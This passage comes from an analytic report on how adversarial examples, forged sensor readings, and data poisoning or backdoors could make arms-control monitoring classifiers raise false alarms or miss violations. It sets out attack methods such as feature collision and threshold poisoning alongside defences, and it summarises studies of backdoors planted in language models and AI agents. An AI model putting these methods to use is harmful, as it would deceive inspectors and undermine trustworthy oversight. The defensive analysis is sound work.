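The attacker could adjust only 64 or 128 numbers, one for each frequency band, yet accuracy fell substantially on all three collections even for small *ε*. Randomly chosen filters did less damage to the models for everyday sounds and spoken words. Training on filtered examples made the models more robust but took up to ten times as long on the larger collections.

Filtering a signal is a convolution, which is also what the ground does to a seismic signal. This suggests, but does not show, that seismic classifiers could have the same weakness. The ground between a source and a station could by chance act as a harmful filter and cause errors without any attacker. A filter applied at the source would also reach every station, because multiplying *S* by *h* multiplies every *Uᵢ* by *h*. If the classifier reacted to that filter in the same way at each station, having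 many stations would offer little protection.

The comparison is limited because the attacks were digital and untargeted, and they mislabelled real sounds rather than making a model detect an event in background noise. Dettmer and colleagues credit Carlini and Wagner with showing that a targeted attack could use small, inaudible changes to a recording to make a speech recogniser produce any chosen phrase. Subramanian (2019) used targeted and untargeted attacks on sound-event classifiers, with full knowledge of the models, to test whether simple changes to the input could serve as a defence. An attacker who could digitally alter a station's record might also be able to make a seismic classifier produce a chosen result. Sending such a delicate change through hundreds of kilometres of rock would be harder.

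### When only one station counts

The protection of having many stations disappears for very small events. The American account of the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 centres on a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Seismologists are generally more cautious about such evidence. Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, call it a critical challenge to reliably distinguish earthquakes, quarry blasts and noise at a single station.

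The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian hazard group, reports that ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. The 2020 event had a magnitude of 2.75, so if the scales are comparable, even the smallest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly. The group's commentator guessed that AI was one reason the event had resurfaced as a possible test, but offered no evidence.

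Larger events are easier to classify. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near the same site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its records at stations across central Asia looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possible reasons why the test-ban organisation (CTBTO) reported no explosion for the 2020 event: the event was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. CTBTO later described two small tremors with estimated positions about 60 km apart, although position estimates for such weak events can be far off.

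At this size, *k* in the calculation above is close to 1, so a source signal has to suit only one or two paths. An attacker who forged a record would still have to get past the signature and convince an analyst, but the analyst would have almost no other records to compare it with.

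## Radio intercepts and facility instrument data

A monitor can check a forged seismic record against other stations that recorded nothing. It may have fewer records to compare when its evidence is a radio signal picked up by a distant receiver or readings from instruments inside a declared nuclear plant. An attacker with a suitable transmitter can send the receiver a false signal, but needs access to the instruments or their data link to change the plant's readings.

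### What a radio classifier takes in

A receiver measures the incoming wave many times a second and stores each measurement as two numbers, which together give the wave's strength and phase. Some classifiers work directly on these numbers, while others convert them into a spectrogram and search it with an object detector of the kind used on photographs.

The classifiers also differ in what they identify. A signal detector shows when and on which frequencies someone is transmitting. A signal-type classifier identifies the modulation, the way the wave carries information. Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, built one that was right 93.48 per cent of the time and could recognise broadcasts from an FM transmitter they had built. A fingerprint classifier identifies the individual transmitter from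 small manufacturing flaws that affect its signal, and a voice classifier identifies the person speaking.

A forger can make a classifier report a particular type of signal by transmitting one, without using an adversarial example. The classifier would label the signal correctly, but analysts would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Individual devices and voices are harder to imitate. They also point to a particular unit or person, so a false report about them could do more to support an accusation.

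### What an attacker on the air cannot control

Suppose an attacker transmits a signal *v* to change how a classifier reads a genuine signal *s*. The receiver records

*r*(*t*) = (*hₛ* ∗ *s*)(*t*) + (*hₐ* ∗ *v*)(*t* − *τ*) + *n*(*t*).

As in the seismic case, *hₛ* and *hₐ* describe how the two paths change the signals, for example through echoes off walls, and *n* is noise. The delay *τ* is the attacker's timing error. The attacker chooses only *v*, so a carefully calculated change can arrive late, distorted or buried in noise.

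The attacker's equipment also distorts the signal. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) found that their transmitter and receiver together shifted the frequency by about 870 Hz. Correcting for this shift and smaller errors raised the success of their attack by up to 20 per cent.

Realistic physical constraints can make attacks on radio-sensing models much less effective. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) reports attacks on models that recognise human activity from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. Such constraints cut the average success rate of a single all-purpose attack signal from 59 to 30 per cent on one dataset and from 72 to 21 per cent on another.

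A forger who invents a whole transmission avoids the timing problem because there is no genuine signal *s* to line up with. The value of *τ* hardly matters as long as the receiver is listening, but the path, the noise and the forger's own equipment still matter.

### An attack that hid signals and added false ones

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, attacked a detector that searches spectrograms for signals. They changed the spectrogram in repeated gradient steps, then converted it back into a signal using the original phases. The altered signal differed from the original by about 1 per cent of its energy on average and about 3 per cent at most.

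The digital, white-box attack cut mean average precision by about a third, from 0.815 to 0.534. Random noise of the same size in the spectrogram had almost no effect.

The attackers wanted to hide signals, but their figures imply that the detector also made more false reports. The share of real signals it found fell from 78.1 to 53.4 per cent, and the share of its reports that were correct fell from 81.1 to 50.7 per cent. That means false reports rose from about 18 to about 52 for every 100 real signals. These counts are rough, because the published figures may be averages over signal types and some false reports may be badly placed boxes around real signals, as with the phantom ships in radar images. The attackers did not choose what the detector falsely reported.

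### The price of a chosen label

An attacker needs far more power to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer than to make it give any wrong answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, measured both kinds of attack on a classifier that distinguishes ten low-power radio devices. They had full knowledge of the model and added the changes directly to its processed input.

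| Goal | Power of the change, relative to the signal | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong device | 1/250,000 (−54 dB) | 96.2% |
| One chosen device | 1/1,000 (−30 dB) | 21.3% |
| One chosen device | about 1/300 (−25 dB) | 71.6% |
| One chosen device | about 1/3 (−5 dB) | 98.9% |

The targeted attack would need between 800 and 80,000 times as much power to match the 96.2 per cent in the first row. The attack also accounts for only part of the 21.3 per cent, because about a tenth of the packets probably came from the chosen device anyway.

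Both attacks calculate a new change for each packet, which is impractical against a live transmission. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a universal change, which can be applied to any packet. A universal change calculated using different devices and a different network from the victim's still caused errors in 81.7 per cent of packets. At high power, a universal change made the classifier attribute every packet to the same device, which would help a forger only if that was the device they wanted to implicate.

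### Tests over the air

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) reports office tests of an attack that hides a drone from detectors that recognise drones by their radio signals. A separate transmitter loops a short waveform, designed to work with any timing, at about a tenth of the drone signal's power. The tests covered five detectors at distances of 3, 5 and 7 m. In 11 of the 15 combinations, the detector missed at least 99 per cent of the drone's signals, compared with less than 10 per cent without the attack.

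This attack aimed to hide drones from the detector. The calculation used only detections that matched a real drone, so the result does not show whether a similar waveform could make a detector report a drone that is not there.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui made a fingerprint classifier attribute their own transmissions to a Bluetooth device they had chosen, without access to the classifier or its receiver. They estimated the device's hardware flaws from its transmissions and built new signals containing the same flaws. This method is closer to a decoy than to an adversarial example, although one version also added a small calculated change. Adding small calculated changes to ordinary signals failed. Larger changes succeeded about 63 per cent of the time, but they required full access to the victim's system and corrupted 14.6 per cent of the message bits.

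A classifier for 12 devices attributed the forged signals to the chosen device more than 97 per cent of the time when the signals were fed straight into it. With 31 devices the rate fell to between 40 and 50 per cent, far above the 3 per cent expected from guessing. The method also worked over the air at 1.5 to 7 m, but less often as the received signal weakened. A classifier that used the rate of change of the signal's phase was the hardest to fool and the most accurate at recognising genuine devices.

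The test favoured the forger in one respect, because the classifier had to attribute every signal to a known device. A monitor that could label signals "unknown" might reject some forgeries. An earlier attack, described in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025), relied on an accomplice who helped the forger adjust the signal. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui repeated that attack, it worked very well with full access to the victim's system but poorly without it.

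I found no over-the-air test from 2025 or 2026 in which an adversarial example forced a signal-type classifier to give a chosen answer. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) describes such an attack, which could make a classifier label one modulation as another specific one, but tests only one that disrupts recognition of genuine signals. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a sender alters its own signals so that an eavesdropper's classifier misreads their type. The experiment used a public dataset and aimed at secrecy. Poisoning the training data may be a better way to force a label. The backdoor attack in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the signal was strong.

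### Voices on an intercepted line

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested a program that identifies speakers from a list of known voices. They used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and compared Carlini and Wagner's optimised attack with cruder changes.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
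| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by only 10 per cent made identification much worse, although listeners could not hear the difference. The researchers concluded that optimised attacks are less effective than traditional tricks, even for an attacker who knows everything. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because they designed the attack against a speech-to-text program but tested it on a speaker-identification program. An attack designed for the speaker-identification program might have done better.

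The percentages include every failure to name the right speaker, and any such failure would help someone hide their identity. A forger needs the program to name one particular person, and lowering the sampling rate gives no control over which person it names. Playing a recording of that person's voice would be simpler.

The optimised attack, however, could make a speech-to-text program transcribe words that no one had said. The researchers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the program transcribed it as "continue forward", while listeners heard no change. The calculation took about a minute for each second of audio.

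Their attempt to send altered recordings by radio failed, but unaltered recordings sent over the same equipment also arrived with too much static to transcribe. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would fare on a better link. Zhang and colleagues cite a later attack on speaker recognition, FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, but they caution that such tests usually place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

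### Readings that make a plant look guilty

Inspectors check a nuclear plant's accounts by calculating a material balance. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities*, give a formula that, for one accounting period, amounts to

*MB* = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A positive balance means some material is unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 1,050 kg. The balance is zero. If someone changes the shipment reading to 145 kg, the balance becomes 5 kg, as if the plant had diverted that much.

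Some false readings would soon be detectable. Lowering the recorded closing stock by 5 kg also produces a positive balance, but that figure becomes the next period's opening stock. Unless the forger keeps altering the data, the next balance will be −5 kg, which a real diversion would not cause. A false shipment reading does not cause this reversal, but it would not match the reading from the receiving plant's scales.

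Small changes spread over many readings are harder to spot. Suppose the balance depends on 100 independent readings, each with a typical error of 0.2 kg. Because the errors partly cancel, the balance has a typical error of √100 × 0.2 = 2 kg. If inspectors investigate any balance above 6 kg, a forger could reach 6 kg by shifting each reading by 0.06 kg in the direction that raises the balance, which is less than a third of the reading's typical error.

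A forger can also target software that looks for patterns in plant data. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States worked with Sandia on a model that searches data from reprocessing plants for suspicious activity (PNNL, 2023). Shoman and Honnold tested a leading classifier on simulated readings from an enrichment plant with four kinds of anomaly. They used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. After training on one kind of anomaly, the classifier scored 1.00 on that kind, 0.84 on another that affected some of the same places in the plant, and 0.00 on the other two.

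This suggests that forged readings would be most likely to cause a false alarm if they imitated an anomaly in the classifier's training data, or at least affected the same part of the plant. The study did not test forged readings, so this is an inference from how the classifier handled simulated anomalies.

In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, Plachinda and Reyes (2022) consider an attacker who intercepts safeguards data on its way to the inspectorate and alters it so that a model's predictions no longer match what the plant is doing. Their example is a state masking a diversion. An attacker with the same access could also fake one, though the paper does not discuss this.

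### An invented shutdown at a real reactor

In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), Dahm, Theos and colleagues at Purdue University tested replay attacks using data from the university's research reactor. In a replay attack, an attacker sends previously recorded readings in place of current ones. Some of the attacks were "false scrams", forged readings of an emergency shutdown.

One system uses a neural network trained only on normal operation to predict eight reactor signals, then looks for large gaps between the predictions and the readings. It detected false data with more than 93 per cent accuracy and less than 1 per cent false positives. A further step separates falsified data from genuine faults. A treaty monitor would need that step too, because software that only flagged the readings as abnormal would raise the false alarm the forger wanted.

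Dahm and colleagues treat forged readings very close to the true values as harmless because they would not disturb the reactor. That assumption is reasonable for reactor control but not for material accounting, where 100 small shifts can add up to an apparent diversion.

### When inspectors can trust only some instruments

Test-ban stations authenticate their instruments' data with digital signatures. Authentication is expensive, and according to Sternat and Phillips (2021), the cost limits how many monitoring systems the IAEA can use. They were testing whether machine learning could be used to draw safeguards conclusions from an array of cheap sensors at an American fuel plant.

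Plant operators collect a lot of data, but inspectors make limited use of it, partly because they cannot easily rule out tampering. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, asked how much it would help to authenticate a subset of the operator's instruments. They developed an algorithm to recognise specific activities in plant data, then used machine learning to assess how hard it would be to conceal those activities by falsifying readings from the other instruments. Their abstract does not quantify the difficulty.

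The study concerns hiding an activity, but authenticated instruments should also hinder a forger who invents one. If a real diversion would change the readings of an authenticated flow meter, the meter's normal readings will contradict a fake diversion that appears only on the other instruments. A forger could still invent an event in a part of the plant that no authenticated instrument measures.

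Authentication would also not stop an operator from disturbing the sensor itself, just as it would not at a seismic station. In either case, inspectors with access to the plant can weigh the material again. Analysts who suspect a forged radio signal can re-examine the recording, but they cannot repeat the measurement once the transmission has ended.

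## Poisoned training sets and reference data

A classifier trained on corrupted examples can misjudge genuine readings, so weighing nuclear material a second time does not fix it, though it does correct a single false reading. A poisoner can corrupt the examples months or years before any alarm, but needs access to them before engineers train the model or set its threshold.

### What a poisoner changes

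The simplest method is to flip labels. An attacker who wants false alarms takes records of innocent events and changes their labels to "violation" without altering the records. Training fits the model to those labels, which moves the boundary between the classes towards the innocent events. The model then flags more events that resemble the relabelled ones. False alarms become more common, but the attacker cannot choose when or where they occur.

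Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly mislabelled 5 to 20 per cent of 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing and measured the effect on accuracy. At 20 per cent, the accuracy of one simple model on the digits fell from 90 to 83 per cent, while a random forest lost less than one percentage point at every rate. Any of the ten classes could be mislabelled as any other, and the classes were similar in size, so the figures measure overall loss of accuracy rather than false alarms.

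A reviewer can catch a flipped label by looking at the example, but correctly labelled poison can pass that check. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describe the basic version, feature collision. Applied to false alarms, it starts from an innocent image *t* that the attacker wants the monitor to flag, a genuine image *b* of a violation, and a copy or close imitation of the model. The attacker then looks for the image *x* that minimises

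‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖².

Here *φ*(*x*) stands for the features of *x*, the numbers the network computes from an image before making its final decision. The first term makes the features of *x* resemble those of the innocent image *t*. The second keeps *x* looking like the violation, and *β* sets the balance between the two. A person checking *x* sees a correctly labeled violation. But a model trained on *x* learns to treat features like those of *t* as signs of a violation, and will probably flag *t* as well.

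In ideal conditions one poisoned example is enough, and the method succeeded against all 1,099 targets in a test that Spirito and colleagues cite. But it affects only the chosen image, and it can fail if the attacker's copy of the model differs slightly from the real one. Later versions surround the target with several poisoned examples, so the copy can be less exact. One of them, Bullseye Polytope, can also average the features of several views of the same object. On photographs of cars, given one view of the target, it succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for its predecessor. The Idaho team generated poisoned images with this method but had not yet trained a model on them.

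A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model err only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and usually changes their labels to the desired answer, so that the model learns to connect the two. Khan and Abusaqer put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of 5 to 20 per cent of their training pictures and gave them all the same label. The models then gave that label to 96.7 to 100 per cent of new pictures with the square. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the backdoor. If the chosen label were "violation", an attacker could cause a false alarm by adding the trigger to a picture. However, the experiment only made models mistake one kind of picture for another and did not make a model find an object in an empty scene.

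| Method | What the attacker changes | False alarms that result |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Labels of innocent events | A general rise |
| Correctly labelled poison | Contents of some violation examples | One chosen event, or close variants of it |
| Backdoor | Contents of some examples, and usually their labels | On demand, wherever the trigger appears |

### Four false entries among twenty

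Violations are rare, so a reference dataset may hold thousands of innocent events and only a handful of violations. A simple example shows how much influence this gives a poisoner. Suppose a monitor gives innocent events an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and gives 20 known violations an average score of 10. The operators set the alarm threshold at 5, midway between the averages. If the scores of innocent events follow a bell curve, 0.6 per cent of innocent events cause a false alarm.

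An attacker now adds *m* innocent events with a score of 0 to the *n* known violations. The new threshold is

*t* = ½ · 10*n*/(*n* + *m*).

Adding four false violations to 20 genuine ones lowers the violations' average to 8.33 and the threshold to 4.17. This triples the false-alarm rate to 1.9 per cent, so the monitor would raise about 1,860 false flags among 100,000 innocent events instead of 620.

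If the dataset held 10,000 genuine violations, the same four entries would lower the threshold by only 0.002, with no visible effect, and the attacker would need 2,000 false entries to triple the rate. The effect depends on the false entries' share of the violations, here one in six, and not on their share of the whole dataset, which might be one in 25,000. Poisoning the innocent class would have much less effect, because adding four events with a score of 10 to 100,000 innocent ones would raise the innocent average by only 0.0004.

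Anyone who plotted the scores would notice four violations with a score of 0. Four false entries with a score of 5 would be less obvious, but they would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 1.1 per cent. Operators can also limit the damage by using the median of the violations' scores instead of the average. The four zeros would then raise the rate only to about 0.9 per cent, if the genuine violations vary as much as the innocent events do.

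Honest labelling mistakes have the same effect as deliberate poisoning. If clerks mislabelled one in 1,000 of 100,000 innocent events as violations, the training set would contain 100 false violations alongside the 20 genuine ones, and the threshold would fall so low that the monitor flagged a third of all innocent events. Audits of seismic catalogues have found label error rates of at least one in 1,000.

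A monitor's own false alarms can also contaminate its reference data. Eggers and Sample (2020), in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, warn that corrupt data fed to a model in operation may skew its results over time. If analysts mistakenly file a false alarm as a known violation, the alarm threshold drops the next time engineers update it, and more false alarms follow.

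### Trucks that became cars

The best experiment on poisoning a rare class in sensor data used traffic noise. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. About 84 per cent were cars and fewer than 3 per cent were trucks. He relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5 per cent of the collection, as cars. A network trained on the altered data labelled 95.7 per cent of new trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

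The figure of 0.5 per cent understates the attack, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks and Dahme relabelled 26 per cent of them. The test set was also small, since one reported rate, 94.87 per cent, matches 37 trucks out of 39. The network was not very good to begin with, because a program that always answered "car" would have been right 84 per cent of the time.

If "truck" stood for "violation", mistaking a truck for a car would be a miss, so the attack would hide violations rather than cause false alarms. Dahme also explains why overall accuracy is a poor warning sign. If a fraction *β* of all examples belongs to the attacked class, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most *β*, which is about 3 percentage points for trucks. This limit conceals attacks that hide violations better than attacks that forge them, because false alarms are errors on the common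 class. Even so, tripling the false-alarm rate in the example above would lower accuracy by only about 1.2 points. The operators would be more likely to notice the tripled number of flags.

Dahme also stamped a trigger on the 48 poisoned recordings, but the network mislabelled trucks at the same rate with and without it, because the relabelling alone had already destroyed its ability to recognise them. An attacker who wants a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered therefore has to leave enough clean examples of the rare class for the network to learn to recognise it.

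Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *RPP* that, with the same number of poisoned examples, backdoors also succeed more often as class sizes become more unequal. They added the trigger to examples of rare classes and relabelled them as the most common class. Three standard methods for finding poisoned examples caught 62, 88 and 99 per cent of them when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but almost none when it was 200 times as large.

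This attack also hides violations rather than causing false alarms. A model trained mostly on common events already tends to answer "common", and an attacker hiding a violation only strengthens that tendency. An attacker who wants a trigger to make the model answer "violation" has to overcome it, although false examples would make up a larger share of the rare class. Neither study tested which effect is stronger.

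### Backdoors in satellite, radio and reactor models

The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reports that the first backdoor experiments on satellite image classifiers used land-use and road-quality images, and describes the threat as serious. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) made the trigger harder to see by removing its fine detail and blending the rest into the coarse shading of an image. The attack worked on four public image datasets, against models that label whole scenes and models that label each pixel. All these attacks were digital. A trigger that changes one land-use label to another could hide a site or falsely indicate one, depending on the label the attacker picks.

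In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker a harder and more realistic task. Their classifier decided whether a satellite image of Shanghai contained a building, and the attacker could not change any labels. The researchers digitally added patches, at plausible positions on land, to between 1 and 30 per cent of the training images. All the patched images were correctly labelled as having no building. The researchers hoped the model would learn to connect the patch with "no building", so that a patch on a roof would later hide the building.

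The attack mostly failed. In seven of eight tests, accuracy on patched buildings stayed between 96 and 101 per cent of its normal level. In the eighth it fell to 89 per cent, but the drop may have been chance, because that test used the smallest share of poisoned images and the effect disappeared when the share rose to 10 per cent.

Lanier and colleagues suggest that their patches varied too much from image to image, or that their classifier was too inaccurate. They also suspect that the model did not need the patch to predict the label, because the absence of buildings was enough. For the same reason, a forger who added patches to correctly labelled images of buildings might teach the model nothing, and a patch on empty ground would then raise no alarm. The team did not test this. According to the *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which geoLab, a research group at William & Mary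 in Virginia, began in 2019, relatively little is known about how easily attackers could compromise such models or how well operators could defend them.

Other backdoors make a detector report objects that do not exist. In the object generation attack of *BadDet* (2022), the attacker inserts a trigger at random places in the training images and teaches the detector to report the trigger as an object of a chosen class. *ODPure* (2026) calls the result a "ghost" detection. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) keeps all the genuine labels in an image and adds many false ones, so that the trigger later produces many spurious candidate objects. This would suit an attacker who wants to overwhelm the analysts.

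Corrupting the data may not be enough to plant such a backdoor in a detector. *BadDet+* (2026) found data poisoning alone unreliable and added a penalty during training, which requires control of the training process. Its attacks relabelled or hid objects, so it is weaker evidence about attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that none of the existing defences it tested coped well with backdoors that affect every object in a scene at once.

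Radio classifiers look easier to poison. In simulations, the attack in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) succeeded about 95 per cent of the time when the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the training signals. Two earlier methods had to poison 12 and 15 per cent to get the same result. The new attack's success rate stayed above 92 per cent even when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal. These attacks make a classifier misidentify the type of a signal that someone is actually sending.

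In the clearest nuclear example of a false alarm produced on demand, Spirito and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that identifies a reactor's state from simulated instrument readings. Before the attack, the model classified 3.6 per cent of readings containing the trigger as a failed feedwater pump. Afterwards it classified 98.4 per cent of them that way, while its accuracy on untouched readings rose from 79 to 83 per cent. A pump failure is a safety event, not a treaty violation, but a model that detects diversion of nuclear material could have the same weakness.

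The Idaho researchers retrained the model themselves, so their experiment represents an attacker who passes on a tampered model, not one who can only corrupt data. Retraining all its layers on clean readings cut the rate to 6.4 per cent. The weights in the last layer usually covered a wider range in tampered models than in clean ones. A simple program could identify tampered models from the average and range of those weights at least 84 per cent of the time, and often every time. The researchers thought this result was suspiciously good.

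### Does more clean data help?

Adding more genuine violations to the data would protect the simple threshold above, because each one pulls the average back towards its true value. It may do much less against a backdoor. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the hidden rule.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly the same as the model and its training set grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The largest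 models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. In fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

The number 250 does not hold for other tasks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use its software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data, and attempts succeeded often only from about 1,000. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), a backdoor planted with correctly labelled examples worked almost every time on film reviews when 1 or 2 per cent of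 the data was poisoned. On hate speech, it never worked at 0.5 per cent and worked only 60 per cent of the time at 10 per cent.

The finding would be of little use against a treaty's own reference dataset, because nobody could slip 250 false entries unnoticed into a list of 20 violations. It matters more for the large general-purpose network on which engineers build a monitor, such as the pretrained vision network in Euratom's camera software. Developers often train such networks on enormous public collections, where a few hundred poisoned images would be hard to find.

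An inspectorate may weaken a backdoor inherited in this way by continuing to train the model on its own clean data. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly eroded their backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether it would survive the full training that follows in practice. None of the few behaviours they tested was a wrong reading of sensor data.

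### Who supplies the examples

A treaty's reference data can come from state declarations, joint measurements, public archives or simulations, and different people could corrupt each one.

Declarations come from the state under inspection, which can falsify them. It would usually do this to hide something, for example by including traces of forbidden work in its description of normal operations so that later traces look routine. A state that wanted to discredit the monitor could instead leave out some of its innocent activities, which would then look suspicious. Inspectors can compare some declarations with their own measurements, but not declarations about events they did not witness.

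Both sides can watch joint measurements, but the host state controls the site and often has access to the equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules under New START. Inspectors who brought their own detectors had to send them 30 days in advance. The host could partly dismantle them during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept them in its own storage between uses. The host needs such access to check that the equipment is safe and does not record secrets, but it could also use the access to tamper with it.

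Many more people handle the data in public archives. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes collecting 202 images of 185 nuclear power plants from Google Earth, partly with web-scraping tools. The satellite operator, the platform or anyone who handled the copies could have changed a picture. The study also used UC Merced, a public land-use collection of 2,100 aerial images that was also used in early backdoor experiments. *CBV* (2026) assumes that an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for others to download it, without knowing anything about their models.

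Synthetic images can fill gaps in the archives. Gastelum and colleagues built Limbo, Sandia's collection of container images, using the results of each validation experiment to improve the next set of images. The rendering software records which objects it draws, so accidental labelling errors should be rare. But someone who controls the software could alter any image. Rendering can also create an accidental backdoor if some artifact appears only in images of containers, because the model might learn to detect the artifact instead of the container.

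Synthetic images can also inherit errors from archives. In one of its two approaches, the nuclear-plant study trained its image generator on six versions of a single photograph of the Neckarwestheim plant in Germany. Altering that photograph would have affected everything the generator learned about nuclear plants.

### Showing that nobody changed the data later

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. Changing a single label changes the hash completely, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the parties record a dataset's hash when they agree on the dataset, engineers can recalculate it before each training run and not start if the hash has changed.

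Dahme's scheme also lets a party check one example without having the whole collection. It works as follows:

1. The software calculates a hash for each example from its identifier, label and files.
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single hash, the root, remains.
3. The owner signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.
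4. The owner publishes the root in a log that allows additions but no deletions.

With this structure, called a Merkle tree, checking one example in a collection of 10,000 takes only about 14 other hashes. Dahme recommends a type of signature designed to resist quantum computers, because an attacker could save signed records now and forge new ones once such computers can break today's keys. This matters in arms control, where records of nuclear tests remain useful for decades.

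As with the signatures on test-ban data, none of this shows that the data were true when the owner signed them. Dahme lists a compromised labelling contractor among the possible attackers. If the contractor flips the labels before anyone calculates the first hash, every later check will succeed, though the signature would at least show who had vouched for the false labels.

Joint curation guards against poisoning of the initial data set. Representatives of several governments examine each example and the evidence for its label, leave out those they cannot agree on, and sign the same root. Each government then keeps a copy. The rarity of violations gives a poisoner much influence, but it also makes checking easier, because a committee can investigate 20 violations one by one. It could not do the same for 100,000 innocent events, but a few false entries among them have little effect on a threshold.

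Joint review should catch most flipped labels and visible triggers. It would probably miss feature-collision attacks, because their images look right and are correctly labelled. It also cannot verify an event for which one state is the only source without separate evidence, such as an air sample or a recording from a neighbouring country.

Operators can use statistical screening to look for poisoned examples that people cannot spot. Lin and colleagues add random noise to each training example and measure how much a preliminary model's answer changes. Triggers usually still work when noise is added, so the model's answers tend to change less for poisoned examples than for clean ones. Unlike the three standard methods, this one kept working when the classes were very unequal in size. But it needs examples that operators already know are clean, and a treaty with 20 known violations can spare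 few of them for screening. Operators can also limit the effect of a few bad examples by training several models on separate parts of the data and having them vote, which a later section covers.

### Testing the detector with the same inputs

Checking the data is not enough if someone has altered the instrument that records them, and checking the hash of the instrument's software may not be enough either. Vavrek and colleagues, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tampered with a gamma-ray detector by replacing two functions in a widely used software library that its measurement program loads while running. The program itself was unchanged, so its hash stayed the same.

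Their test treats the detector as a whole. Before handing it over, the inspector puts a known radioactive source in front of it and makes a series of measurements with secret, randomly chosen settings, such as voltage, signal amplification and clock time. After the host returns the detector, the inspector repeats the same settings in the same order. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly. The inspector compares each pair of spectra, which show how many gamma rays the detector counted at each energy, using

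*χ*²/*ν* = (1/*J*) Σⱼ (*pⱼ* − *p′ⱼ*)²/(*pⱼ* + *p′ⱼ*).

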